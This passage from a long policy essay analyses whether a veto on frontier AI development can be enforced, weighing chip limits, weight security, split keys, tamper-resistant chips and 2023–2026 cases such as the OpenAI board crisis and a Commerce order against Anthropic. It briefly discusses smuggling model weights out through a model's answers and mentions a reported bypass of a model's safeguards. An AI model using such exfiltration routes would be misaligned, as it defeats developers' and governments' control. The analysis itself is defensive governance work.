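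Barnett classes five of the 15 as almost impossible to reverse, among them better algorithms and the creation or release of a dangerous model. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so once a dangerous one exists, inspectors can no longer concentrate on large data centres. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many chips and in many saved checkpoints, which makes deletion even harder to prove.

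Limits on large data centres could also fail if researchers learned to train one model across many small, legal clusters. Inspectors might then have to monitor clusters too small to find easily, or look for suspicious traffic between them. Better algorithms would also weaken the limits by reducing the computing needed to train a model. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three to 60 a year. If a single consumer graphics card could eventually train a dangerous model, controlling chips would no longer work.

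The prospect of a veto could make it harder to enforce. Barnett suggests that states expecting a ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips beforehand. A long public negotiation would give them time, so R could fall before anyone signed.

Nobody knows how far any of these changes can go before restraint becomes impossible, so Barnett recommends acting early. Governments could track chips, keep their production in few countries, and encourage small customers to rent computing instead of buying chips. Barnett expects these steps to cost relatively little. This argument doesn't establish how early governments need to act, and it would have supported the same steps years ago. But a government can decide that a register of chips is worth having without knowing the exact deadline.

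### How much time the American lead allows

If governments can't agree on a pause, the United States could try to slow down alone and rely on its lead over China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He thought companies could coordinate to gain this time without giving up the American lead.

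In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. Amodei thinks people can make the risks from AI "very small" with the right choices.

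Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, replied that getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to reach a deal with China. If China were determined to race, he would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks Amodei is relying on a domestic slowdown, though Amodei doesn't say so explicitly and his September plan included coordination with China.

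The waiting periods would delay advanced AI by much less than a year or two. Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to add 3.5 to 5 months to the time it takes to develop AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent.

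A delay of four or five months would fit within a seven-month lead. Whether the lead could cover a delay of a year or two depends on how fast China could advance if American companies slowed down, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They divide Chinese capability into what China produces itself and what it gets from the United States, and pay particular attention to distillation because it may matter a lot and American companies can do something about it.

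In Gan's equations, the time a leader can gain by slowing down depends heavily on how fast the follower's own research runs. In the main calibration, it runs at 13% of the leader's pace. A leader that slowed almost to that pace would take about 47 months, instead of 18, to get from automating software engineering for AI to surpassing all human scientists, and would still finish first. It would gain 29 months, more than Amodei asked for. If the follower worked at 53% of the leader's pace, as Parrack's figures suggest, a leader that slowed to the same pace would take about 26 months and gain only eight.

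Parrack nevertheless thinks the United States has enough of a lead to slow down, because its most important advantage is having about nine times as much compute as China. Even if China caught up in research, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* also describes a substantial compute lead for democracies. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that in November Amodei answered worries about China by saying that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that America has other ways to restrain China.

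More AI workers might protect the United States from being overpowered, but they wouldn't stop China from losing control of its own AI. In Gan's simulation, a race at full speed carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, with 67 points coming from the leader's AI and 13 from the follower's. If the leader slows as much as it can without being overtaken, the total falls only to 72%. The leader's AI then contributes 13 points, but the follower's contributes 59 because the dangerous period lasts longer.

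These figures describe a scenario and depend partly on Gan's assumption that the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader does at full speed. But they support Lifland's argument that even a long American lead can't make the risk very small while China keeps racing.

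## Making a violator slower and the response faster

A veto holder can widen the margin in R > D + ℓ by slowing the violator's rebuild or by speeding up detection and response. Adding a month to the rebuild widens the margin as much as cutting a month from detection or response.

Many measures that slow a violator also slow the response, because the countries that would have to respond often rely on the same inputs. If two rivals delete their best models, a violator needs longer to rebuild, but so does a rival that planned to respond by restarting its own programme. Secrecy can keep methods from a violator, but it also makes a laboratory harder to inspect. The net effect depends heavily on the planned response. Cutting the power to a data centre requires no model and no new chips, so a veto holder that relies on this can take inputs away from everyone without slowing its own response much.

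### Protecting weights and methods

Better security can stop a party from stealing finished weights. In the earlier illustrations, a party with chips and staff needs about two weeks if it has the weights and about six months if it doesn't.

The American research organisation RAND (2024) defined five security levels for model weights, based on the attackers each level should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the levels to secret training methods. The last column of the table gives an example of the extra protection it proposes for methods at each level.

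| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Added protection for secret methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intrusions on key devices |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | No personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Strict travel rules and a duty to report relationships |
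| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | No remote work, and living quarters on site |

For weights, RAND's level 2 keeps all copies on servers and off laptops. At level 3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Level 4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the storage system. Such a limit works because the weights are so large:

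time to copy = size of the weights ÷ permitted output rate

Copying a terabyte of weights out takes 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but more than three years at ten kilobytes per second. Even if outgoing data is limited, the model's answers must reach customers, and a thief might hide pieces of the weights in them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the answers for hidden data, so that secret copying would take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

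*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That estimate seems too high for a thief who could instead download an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier. It is more plausible for a group that couldn't train a frontier model at all, or during a pause that has also stopped open-weight developers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed public cases of weight theft as of December 2025. (The LLaMA and Mistral leaks came from people who already had access.) The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety, since a competent thief would keep quiet. Some of the missing protections, such as secure buildings and hardware supply chains, would probably take years to put in place. The first revision of a detailed standard for level 5, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), came out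 only in May 2026.

Even perfect security against theft would not stop a developer from using its own weights. The security levels help a developer defend itself against outsiders and disloyal staff, but a vetoed developer already controls the servers and employs the guards. To bind the developer, the veto holder must control the keys, the chips or the weights.

Methods are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways methods could leak. Workshop participants said that some of the most valuable ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Their main remedy is to divide the research into compartments, so that nobody knows all of it. A faction that left would then take only some of the methods with it, unless it had recruited from every important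 compartment.

It is unclear how many months secrecy would add. A stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips and engineers to apply it, so secrecy slows well-equipped rivals the most. It also slows the laboratory that adopts it, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. A leader that may have to restart quickly would have to accept that slowdown in advance.

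### Deleting weights

Deleting a finished model takes it away from its developer as well as from thieves. On the assumptions in the illustrations, deletion would add about three months to a year to the reconstitution time of a party that kept its chips, staff and code. The open-weight baseline limits this gain, and a hidden copy removes it. The developer could also train a new model on the deleted model's stored answers.

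If inspectors can't confirm the deletion, the honest side may end up worse off. Suppose two rivals agree to delete their models and one secretly keeps a copy. The cheat can still have its model running in two weeks, so its R is unchanged. The honest side could have responded just as quickly before the agreement, but now needs six months. Storing the weights under joint control would reduce this danger, because the partners could release them to the injured side.

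### Limiting chips

A cap on chip production reduces future compute, so it adds little to R at first but slows its later decline. In Gan's model, two years of growing compute cut the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 5.74. If the follower's research capacity grew half as fast, it would have as much after two years as it would otherwise have had after one, and catching up would take at least 8.6 months. A complete halt in production would do more to keep R from falling, and R might even grow as old chips wore out.

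Production is a convenient place to apply the limit. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Aarne and Petrie noted in 2025 that no single state had a complete supply chain for frontier chips, and they think tracking the supply chain would be enough to enforce a cap on the world's data-centre compute.

The main weakness of a halt in chip production is the existing stock of chips, which a party could still use after the factories closed and could add to if it saw the halt coming. But the halt would hardly slow the response, because other countries wouldn't need new chips to cut off a data centre or restart an existing programme.

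A government could also deprive its own companies of chips by claiming the chips for itself. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the US president might use the Defense Production Act to direct so much computing to a government project that nobody else could carry out a frontier training run. This would effectively ban private frontier training without nationalising any company, though it is contested whether the president could do it without approval from Congress or the courts. A company cut off from chips would keep its staff and files, so its R would depend mainly on whether it could find chips abroad.

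### Limiting research and tying software to hardware

Limits on research are meant to stop better methods from reducing the compute a rebuild needs. They would matter most to a project with few chips. With 50,000 H100-equivalents, a run of 10²⁷ operations takes about 19 months. If the compute needed for the same result halved every eight months, the project could match that result in only ten weeks after two years of progress. A research ban that worked perfectly would preserve more than 16 months of R for this project, but only about seven weeks for one with ten times as many chips.

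Enforcement would be difficult because researchers can test many ideas on small clusters, and a published idea is available to everyone. Under the narrower rule in Forethought's proposed project, members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project only if the project approved the run and could check that they weren't giving the model the ability to automate AI research. That rule wouldn't restrict ordinary research, but a member could still improve its methods in smaller runs.

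Davidson suggests that legal projects could write software that runs well only on their own supervised chips. Nobody seems to have estimated how long this would delay a hidden project. In the illustration of a party with staff and money, adapting code to a new cluster took a month, and deliberately incompatible hardware might stretch that to several. But AI is good at this kind of engineering, and a thief who understood the underlying idea could write new code. Unlike most of the other measures, this one would slow the hidden project without slowing legal ones. It would not slow a state that broke out in its own supervised data centres, where the software would already run well.

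### How much time the measures gain in Gan's model

Gan compares three ways of slowing a follower that would otherwise need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. For each, the table also shows how long the leader could pause without losing its lead, and the chance of catastrophe if it paused that long while the follower kept racing.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time (months) | Longest pause (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
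|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 12.0 | 29% |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 | 13.4 | 24% |
| Own research slowed by a quarter | 13.5 | 13.5 | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 | 15.2 | 18% |

The first two changes represent restrictions on hardware, and the third represents better protection of methods. Because the cuts differ in size, the results don't show that secrecy works better than chip controls. In the simpler catch-up formula, halving diffusion gives 16.3 months and halving the follower's own research gives 16.4, so equal cuts add almost the same delay. A 10% cut to either adds about 0.6 months. So the choice depends on which cut governments could achieve and what it would cost them, neither of which the model covers.

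The table also understates the value of slower compute growth, because it gives catch-up times only for the start of a pause. By the end of the pause's second year, halving compute growth would add almost three months to the catch-up time, about as much as halving diffusion adds on the first day.

None of these gains is large. Speeding up the response by two months would widen the margin more than cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter would.

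### Preparing the response

Much of ℓ is time that governments spend passing on information and deciding what to do. They can do some of this in advance. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends detailed plans for emergencies such as the theft of a model's weights or a rival's sudden breakthrough. She also suggests an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

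Saving eight or nine hours would matter if a breakout took days, but it would matter little if governments spent months disputing the evidence. An agreement could save more time by specifying which findings justify which response.

### Splitting the keys

Some proposals would enforce the veto by technical means, so that a party can't go ahead without its partners' help. In Forethought's proposed nine-state project, the model's weights would be divided, and six founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock it. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches.

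These controls are mainly meant to restrain the United States, which would have 52% of the votes. Under the draft treaty, major decisions, including enforcement of the project's own rules, need two thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any formal action against itself. The kill switches would let the others act without a vote. The proposal doesn't say whether one founder could use a switch alone. If one founder could, the response would be very fast, but any of nine governments could shut down the project. If several had to agree, a violator would have time to cut the connection.

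Split keys protect a model only while its weights are encrypted. Chips need decrypted weights to run the model, so whoever controls the building might be able to copy them from memory. RAND's level 4 would reduce this risk with confidential computing, in which processors decrypt data only inside a protected area. The project would also need this protection during training, or the company training the model could keep a copy of the weights before anyone split the keys.

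If the controls worked, how much a partner could rebuild after walking out would depend on what it had at home. The United States would probably keep the company that had trained the model, along with its staff and code. Even if the others disabled the project's data centres, the country could use the commercial chips on its territory. It would then resemble the party with chips and staff in the illustrations, whose R is about six months. New Zealand, another founder, would leave with one useless part of a key and few chips. It might need years unless it settled for an open-weight model.

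So splitting the keys would bind the weakest partners most, although the main reason to do it is to bind the strongest one. Six months is still far better than the two weeks the United States might need if it could take the weights. The other founders would have to use that time well. Any six of them could also unlock the model and leave together.

### Chips that enforce joint rules

Aarne and Petrie's flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would build the veto into a tamper-resistant processor attached to every new AI chip. In the basic version, a small group of major states or blocs, called approvers, would all have to sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules would expire after, for example, three months, but a majority of approvers could extend it, so one state couldn't shut down the world's chips by refusing to sign.

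If a state left the agreement, its chips would keep enforcing the old rules until those rules expired, and would then lock. Its R would be the time it needed to defeat the protection or obtain ordinary chips. Building a complete supply chain could take many years, which would make this the strongest of the designs. But a state with a hidden stock of older chips could start at once. China's smuggled chips alone could probably complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about six weeks.

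Tampering is the other weak point. If inspectors examined one in every thousand finished devices, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 devices compromised in the factory. But an attacker who only wanted to extract a model might need just one compromised device, and inspectors would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it.

The worst failure would be a flaw that let one state free all its chips while everyone else's still obeyed the rules. The hardware would then be holding back the countries that had to respond. Aarne and Petrie show why this matters with a simple model of two rivals. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, winning a race is worth W, and losing or a catastrophe is worth nothing. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability p, and otherwise the first to cheat wins with probability q, cheating doesn't pay as long as

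W × (1 − p) × q < 1

With W at 1.5 and p at 10%, the agreement is stable if q, the first cheater's chance of winning, is below 74%. If W is 2, the limit falls to 56%. These values are assumptions, but anything that delays the honest side raises q and makes cheating more attractive.

For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think that chips that only report what they are doing might support a more stable agreement than chips that enforce rules. A country that caught its rival cheating could immediately use its own chips freely. But the rival could too, and both would already have large amounts of unrestricted compute. If a few hours of cheating could give one side a lasting advantage, enforcement might be safer.

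### What a stronger veto costs

Some of the burden falls on the people who build AI. At the highest security levels, researchers would need government-style vetting, give up remote work and perhaps live on site. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that such measures would be expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. Chip owners would also have to register their hardware and accept inspections.

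Everyone else would lose some of the benefits of AI. Limits on chips would make even harmless models more expensive to run, and limits on research would delay useful applications along with dangerous ones. Forethought worries that a joint project could be bureaucratic and innovate less than private companies. A slow project might also fall behind competitors outside it, which would weaken its veto.

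The greatest danger may be the power that a strong veto gives to whoever controls it. If a chip needs a regular licence from a government, that government can shut down a critic or a commercial rival. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting any one of several major states issue the licence, so that a user would lose access only if all of them refused. They would also keep enforcement off people's personal devices.

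Another safeguard would be a baseline of computation that nobody could block. Small clusters with slow outside connections could run anything, and models that the authorities had once approved as safe could stay in use permanently. A hospital could then keep using its AI during a dispute between governments. The baseline would be very hard to build into early versions of the chips. A generous one would also give a violator more computation to use, especially if better methods made small clusters capable of dangerous work.

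Requiring more states to approve each rule has a similar drawback. It makes it harder for one government to use the system against its enemies, but new restrictions have to wait until the approver least worried about AI agrees to them.

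## Is a slow rebuild necessary or sufficient? Tests on real vetoes

Lengthening R is expensive, so it matters whether R determines if a veto holds. A slow rebuild would be shown unnecessary if a veto held against a party able to rebuild within days, and insufficient if a veto failed against a party that needed years. As far as is publicly known, nobody has yet vetoed a frontier training run and then had to stop the developer from repeating it elsewhere. The nearest cases are a boardroom dispute, an export order, and the long history of countries that could build nuclear weapons but haven't.

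### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the nonprofit's board could dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The technology news site GeekWire has reconstructed what happened when it did, drawing on more than 200 documents from a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought against OpenAI. (A jury later found that Musk had sued too late, as Semafor reports, so the verdict did not settle whose account of events is right.)

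On Thursday 16 November the directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would take over from Altman the next day. They dismissed him at noon on Friday, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he and the head of research resigned within hours. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, heard about the decision only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did.

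On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. By evening the papers were ready to file on Monday morning. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* (2025), Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, recalls a proposal that weekend for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He opposed it and the other directors were more supportive, but the talks soon ended over practical obstacles he could not identify.

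On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella (2023) also wrote that he looked forward to working with Shear. Microsoft was keeping its partnership with OpenAI while offering jobs to its staff.

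On Monday the staff sent the board a letter, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces. They threatened to join Altman at Microsoft unless every director resigned, and said Microsoft had promised every employee a job. By the end of the day 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever was one of them. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Only one of the four directors, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

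The dispute was not about a training run or a release. Helen Toner, another of the four, said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission (Fortune, 2023). WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI chose to review the events (OpenAI, 2023), found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The dismissal is still a reasonable test of what a board can enforce. If a chief executive ignored a board's refusal to release a model, the board could dismiss him as a last resort, but it might then face the same staff and the same investor.

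### What Microsoft already held

Nadella described Microsoft's position when he testified in Musk's case in May 2026. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Microsoft had invested $13 billion and built supercomputers for OpenAI. In return it had an exclusive licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could sell it too. Microsoft was also entitled to OpenAI's know-how and could place 20 of its employees inside the company. After Altman's dismissal, Nadella had told New York magazine that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability" (quoted in The American Bazaar).

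That was probably too confident. GeekWire reports that Nadella also spoke at the trial of "a massive dependency on OpenAI", because Microsoft had left much of the core development to OpenAI and diverted scarce computing away from its own researchers. Microsoft had the chips and the licence, but OpenAI's staff had most of the know-how, which the job offer would have brought to Microsoft.

Under the licence, Microsoft would lose access to later models if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. The directors could hardly have claimed this about GPT-4, and Microsoft would have kept the models it already had even after such a declaration.

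Microsoft could therefore have kept existing models running with little or no interruption. On the assumptions used earlier, a party with chips and staff would need about six months to train a new model. Moving more than 700 people would not have been easy, though. Microsoft estimated that matching their pay and shares would cost roughly $25 billion. Nadella testified that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", but he was more afraid that they would go to a competitor.

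The board did not need to detect any of this, because Nadella had announced it. But the board had no obvious way to stop it, since Microsoft owned the supercomputers and had a licence to the technology. If there is no countermeasure, ℓ is infinite, and the veto fails the test R > D + ℓ however long the rebuild takes.

A short R also mattered because it made leaving more attractive. The board gave in after five days, before anyone had rebuilt anything. If Altman's team had faced 13 months of work, like the party with staff and money but no chips, employees would have lost more by leaving and fewer might have signed. Rebuild time can therefore decide a dispute even if nobody starts to rebuild, because it changes what each side expects to lose if talks fail.

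Sutskever testified that he voted to bring Altman back because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. He also recalled Toner telling the executives that destroying the company would be consistent with its mission. A board united behind Toner's view could have held out longer. But most of the work would then have continued at Microsoft, so the nonprofit would have lost its company without stopping much.

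### Did the board lose because it did not explain itself?

The board's failure to explain Altman's firing is a serious rival explanation for its reversal. The directors had a 52-page memo from Sutskever accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, yet they gave the staff little more than the phrase about candour. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that at one meeting, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and threatened to quit if they did neither. Nadella couldn't get clear reasons either, and Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he called the episode "amateur city".

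Sutskever's testimony supports this explanation. He said that the board was inexperienced and had rushed, and that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. Much of his memo relied on accounts from Murati that he did not check with the other people involved. Within days Murati had signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

The timing also suggests that Microsoft's offer did not start the revolt. That weekend, a Microsoft executive wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had already told Altman and Brockman they would resign. Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, whether or not they could rebuild OpenAI elsewhere. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) judged that the deal was almost certain to fail without him.

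A good explanation would probably have kept more people on the board's side, though perhaps not the ones who mattered most. Brockman and the head of research had resigned by Friday night, and a small group of senior people can do a lot with Microsoft's chips. Even without Microsoft's offer, the board's silence could have led to mass resignations. The silence probably better explains why so many people were angry, and the offer why they could threaten to leave with so little risk to themselves. One episode can't show whether either alone would have been enough to produce that threat.

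### The order against Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order covered foreigners in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

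The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

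Bloomberg published the order on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce can use to tell a company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this one unprecedented in breadth. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

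This was a weak basis for the order. The rule concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from everywhere. Using a model over the internet also probably doesn't count as receiving an export, because the weights and code never leave the company's servers. Commerce had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The day before the letter became public, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal framework was "facially plausible". Gizmodo reports that a former Commerce adviser who read the letter thought it might not restrict chatbot access at all. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

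The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned the next day. The restriction had lasted 18 days. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, and promises the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about failed safeguards and a share of computing for joint research. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

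### Whether rivals caught up

OpenAI announced a comparable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 June, two weeks after the order. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol was competitive with an earlier Mythos model on a hacking benchmark while writing about a third as much text. On a coding benchmark, Sol scored 88.8% and Mythos 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder. Both comparisons come from OpenAI's own figures.

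But the government had asked OpenAI to limit Sol at first to a small group of partners, which *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes as organisations the government had approved. OpenAI set the public release for 9 July, eight days after Fable had returned, according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). Anthropic lost much less ground than it might have, partly because the government was also holding back its main rival.

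Other developers did not need to catch up on the particular abilities that prompted the order. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If that is right, the order stopped Anthropic from offering Fable but left the disputed capability available to anyone with another suitable model.

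### Why Anthropic complied

Anthropic kept its weights and computers, so it could have turned the models back on almost at once, which means R was close to zero for the company. The veto held anyway, so a slow rebuild is not always necessary for a veto to bind.

This veto held partly because Fable was a public service. A secret programme may succeed before anyone notices it, but a company can't secretly sell a model to hundreds of millions of people. If Anthropic had restored access, the government would have known within hours and could have acted. A service is also valuable to the company only while it keeps running, so the government could have stopped it on any day. The original argument's third premise, that others can stop a violation only before it finishes, doesn't apply to this kind of activity.

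The company also risked losing a great deal if it moved the model abroad, however quickly engineers could have copied the files. It had recently raised money at a $965 billion valuation and confidentially filed to go public, according to Fortune (2026). Its staff, customers and rented data centres were largely within reach of American law.

Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied within hours, without waiting for a court to decide. The order may not have been lawful, so this compliance doesn't by itself show that the law bound Anthropic. The expected consequences of defying the government were probably enough to make it comply, whoever was right about the export rules. Anthropic had also said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair statutory process, so it was not entirely unwilling.

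Eighteen days is also a short test. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, argues that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts three months, the order used up a fifth of it. A year-long ban would have used up all of it and given Anthropic much more reason to fight in court or look for a friendlier country.

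The order also covered only the use of finished models. It did not stop the company from training the next one, and training would have been much harder for outsiders to observe. To enforce a ban on training, the government would need inspectors or informants as well as a letter, and D would no longer be a matter of hours.

Microsoft once had a veto over OpenAI that did not depend on how long a rebuild would take. A 2019 agreement gave Microsoft approval rights over major changes to OpenAI's structure, so OpenAI needed its consent to complete its 2025 conversion into a more conventional company. A large investment from SoftBank depended on the conversion. Copying weights or hiring engineers would not have helped OpenAI, because the veto applied to the company itself. The two negotiated, and Microsoft gave up some of its rights but ended up with a 27% stake, access to OpenAI's technology until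 2032 and a promise of $250 billion in cloud purchases. The veto bound OpenAI, but Microsoft was willing to sell its consent, and the holder of a safety veto might also be willing to sell.

### Countries that could build the bomb and haven't

Japan has the industry, the engineers and the material to make nuclear weapons. It keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home, and the IAEA counts eight kilograms as enough for one bomb. Estimates of how long Japan would need range from about six months to several years. A Japanese government study, reported by the Sankei Shimbun in 2006, estimated that a prototype would take three to five years, so the common belief that Japan could build a bomb almost overnight may be wrong. But even several years is not long for a wealthy country that has had the underlying technology for decades.

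Japan has good reasons not to try. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made nuclear weapons deeply unpopular there, the United States has promised to defend it, and its nuclear power stations depend on foreign uranium that it has agreed to use only for peaceful purposes. A secret study in the late 1960s found that Japan could make nuclear weapons but that doing so would isolate it without making it much safer. Germany and the Netherlands also have enrichment plants but no nuclear weapons of their own. About thirty countries have built plants that could enrich uranium or separate plutonium, but only ten are known or widely believed to have made nuclear weapons.

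These countries show that a short R need not lead to a breakout, but not that a veto can bind a determined party when R is short, because a veto on something nobody wants to do has not really been tested. Japan's motives are also hard to infer, because a government that expects to lose its main ally and its fuel supply if it builds a bomb may look as though it has no interest in one.

South Korea and Taiwan are better tests of a veto, because both worked secretly towards nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The United States pressed South Korea to stop, and France dropped a plan to sell it a plutonium separation plant. Taiwan's programme continued until 1988, when a senior scientist defected to the United States with evidence of it. The United States then pressed Taiwan into shutting down the reactor involved. Neither country had a finished weapon, so there was still time to intervene, and both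 depended on the United States for their defence. Time and dependence probably both mattered, but it is hard to say which mattered more.

A government can also change its policy much faster than it can build a factory. In the mid-1960s Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, told American officials that if China had nuclear weapons, Japan should have them too. After American assurances of protection, he announced in 1967 that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. A change in the other direction could follow an election or the loss of an ally. A long R is therefore useful even when a country currently has no wish to defect, because it gives others time to talk the country out of a later decision to do so.

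AI developers are less likely to lose interest. A more capable model might earn revenue and help its owner's hospitals and factories, while a nuclear weapon does none of these things. So a veto on AI will probably have to restrain more parties that want to go ahead, and some of them will be companies.

### A slow rebuild that nobody stops

A slow rebuild and quick detection are not sufficient for a binding veto. If a country needs two years to rebuild a forbidden model and inspectors discover the project in the first month, but nobody tries to stop it, the country will still have its model in month 24.

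The test R > D + ℓ gives the right answer here only because ℓ is infinite when governments never decide. An analyst who knows that R is 24 months and D is one month still can't tell whether the veto binds without estimating ℓ, which depends on politics that are much harder to estimate than chips or training time.

It may be more useful to think of the decision as a chance that recurs every month. Let h be the chance that governments decide to act in a given month if they haven't already, and a the number of months their action needs to take effect. Then

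chance of stopping the rebuild = 1 − (1 − h)^(R − D − a)

Assume that D is one month, a is three months and h is 5%. Governments would stop a two-year rebuild 64% of the time and a six-month rebuild only 10% of the time. A four-year rebuild would raise the chance to 90%. But if h were 0.5%, the chance would be about 10% for two years and 20% for four. If h were zero, no amount of rebuild time would help. (Nobody has measured h, and these values only illustrate the calculation.)

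A longer rebuild therefore gives reluctant governments more chances to change their minds, which helps only if they are still undecided. Assuming that h stays the same may also be too generous, because governments that tolerate a project for a year may get used to it, and the violator will have had time to prepare its defences. Other governments had more than three years' warning before North Korea's first nuclear test but were unwilling to accept the consequences of stopping it by force, although two governments did eventually use force against Iran's nuclear programme.

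The will to act can change within weeks. In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an order on AI about three hours before the ceremony. The order would have set up a voluntary review of new models and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that Sacks had phoned Trump that morning, and that Trump said he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. The White House released a version of the order on 2 June, and ten days later Commerce used a much stronger power to shut down Fable. An estimate of h based on the cancelled ceremony would have been badly wrong by mid-June.

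### Where rebuild time decides

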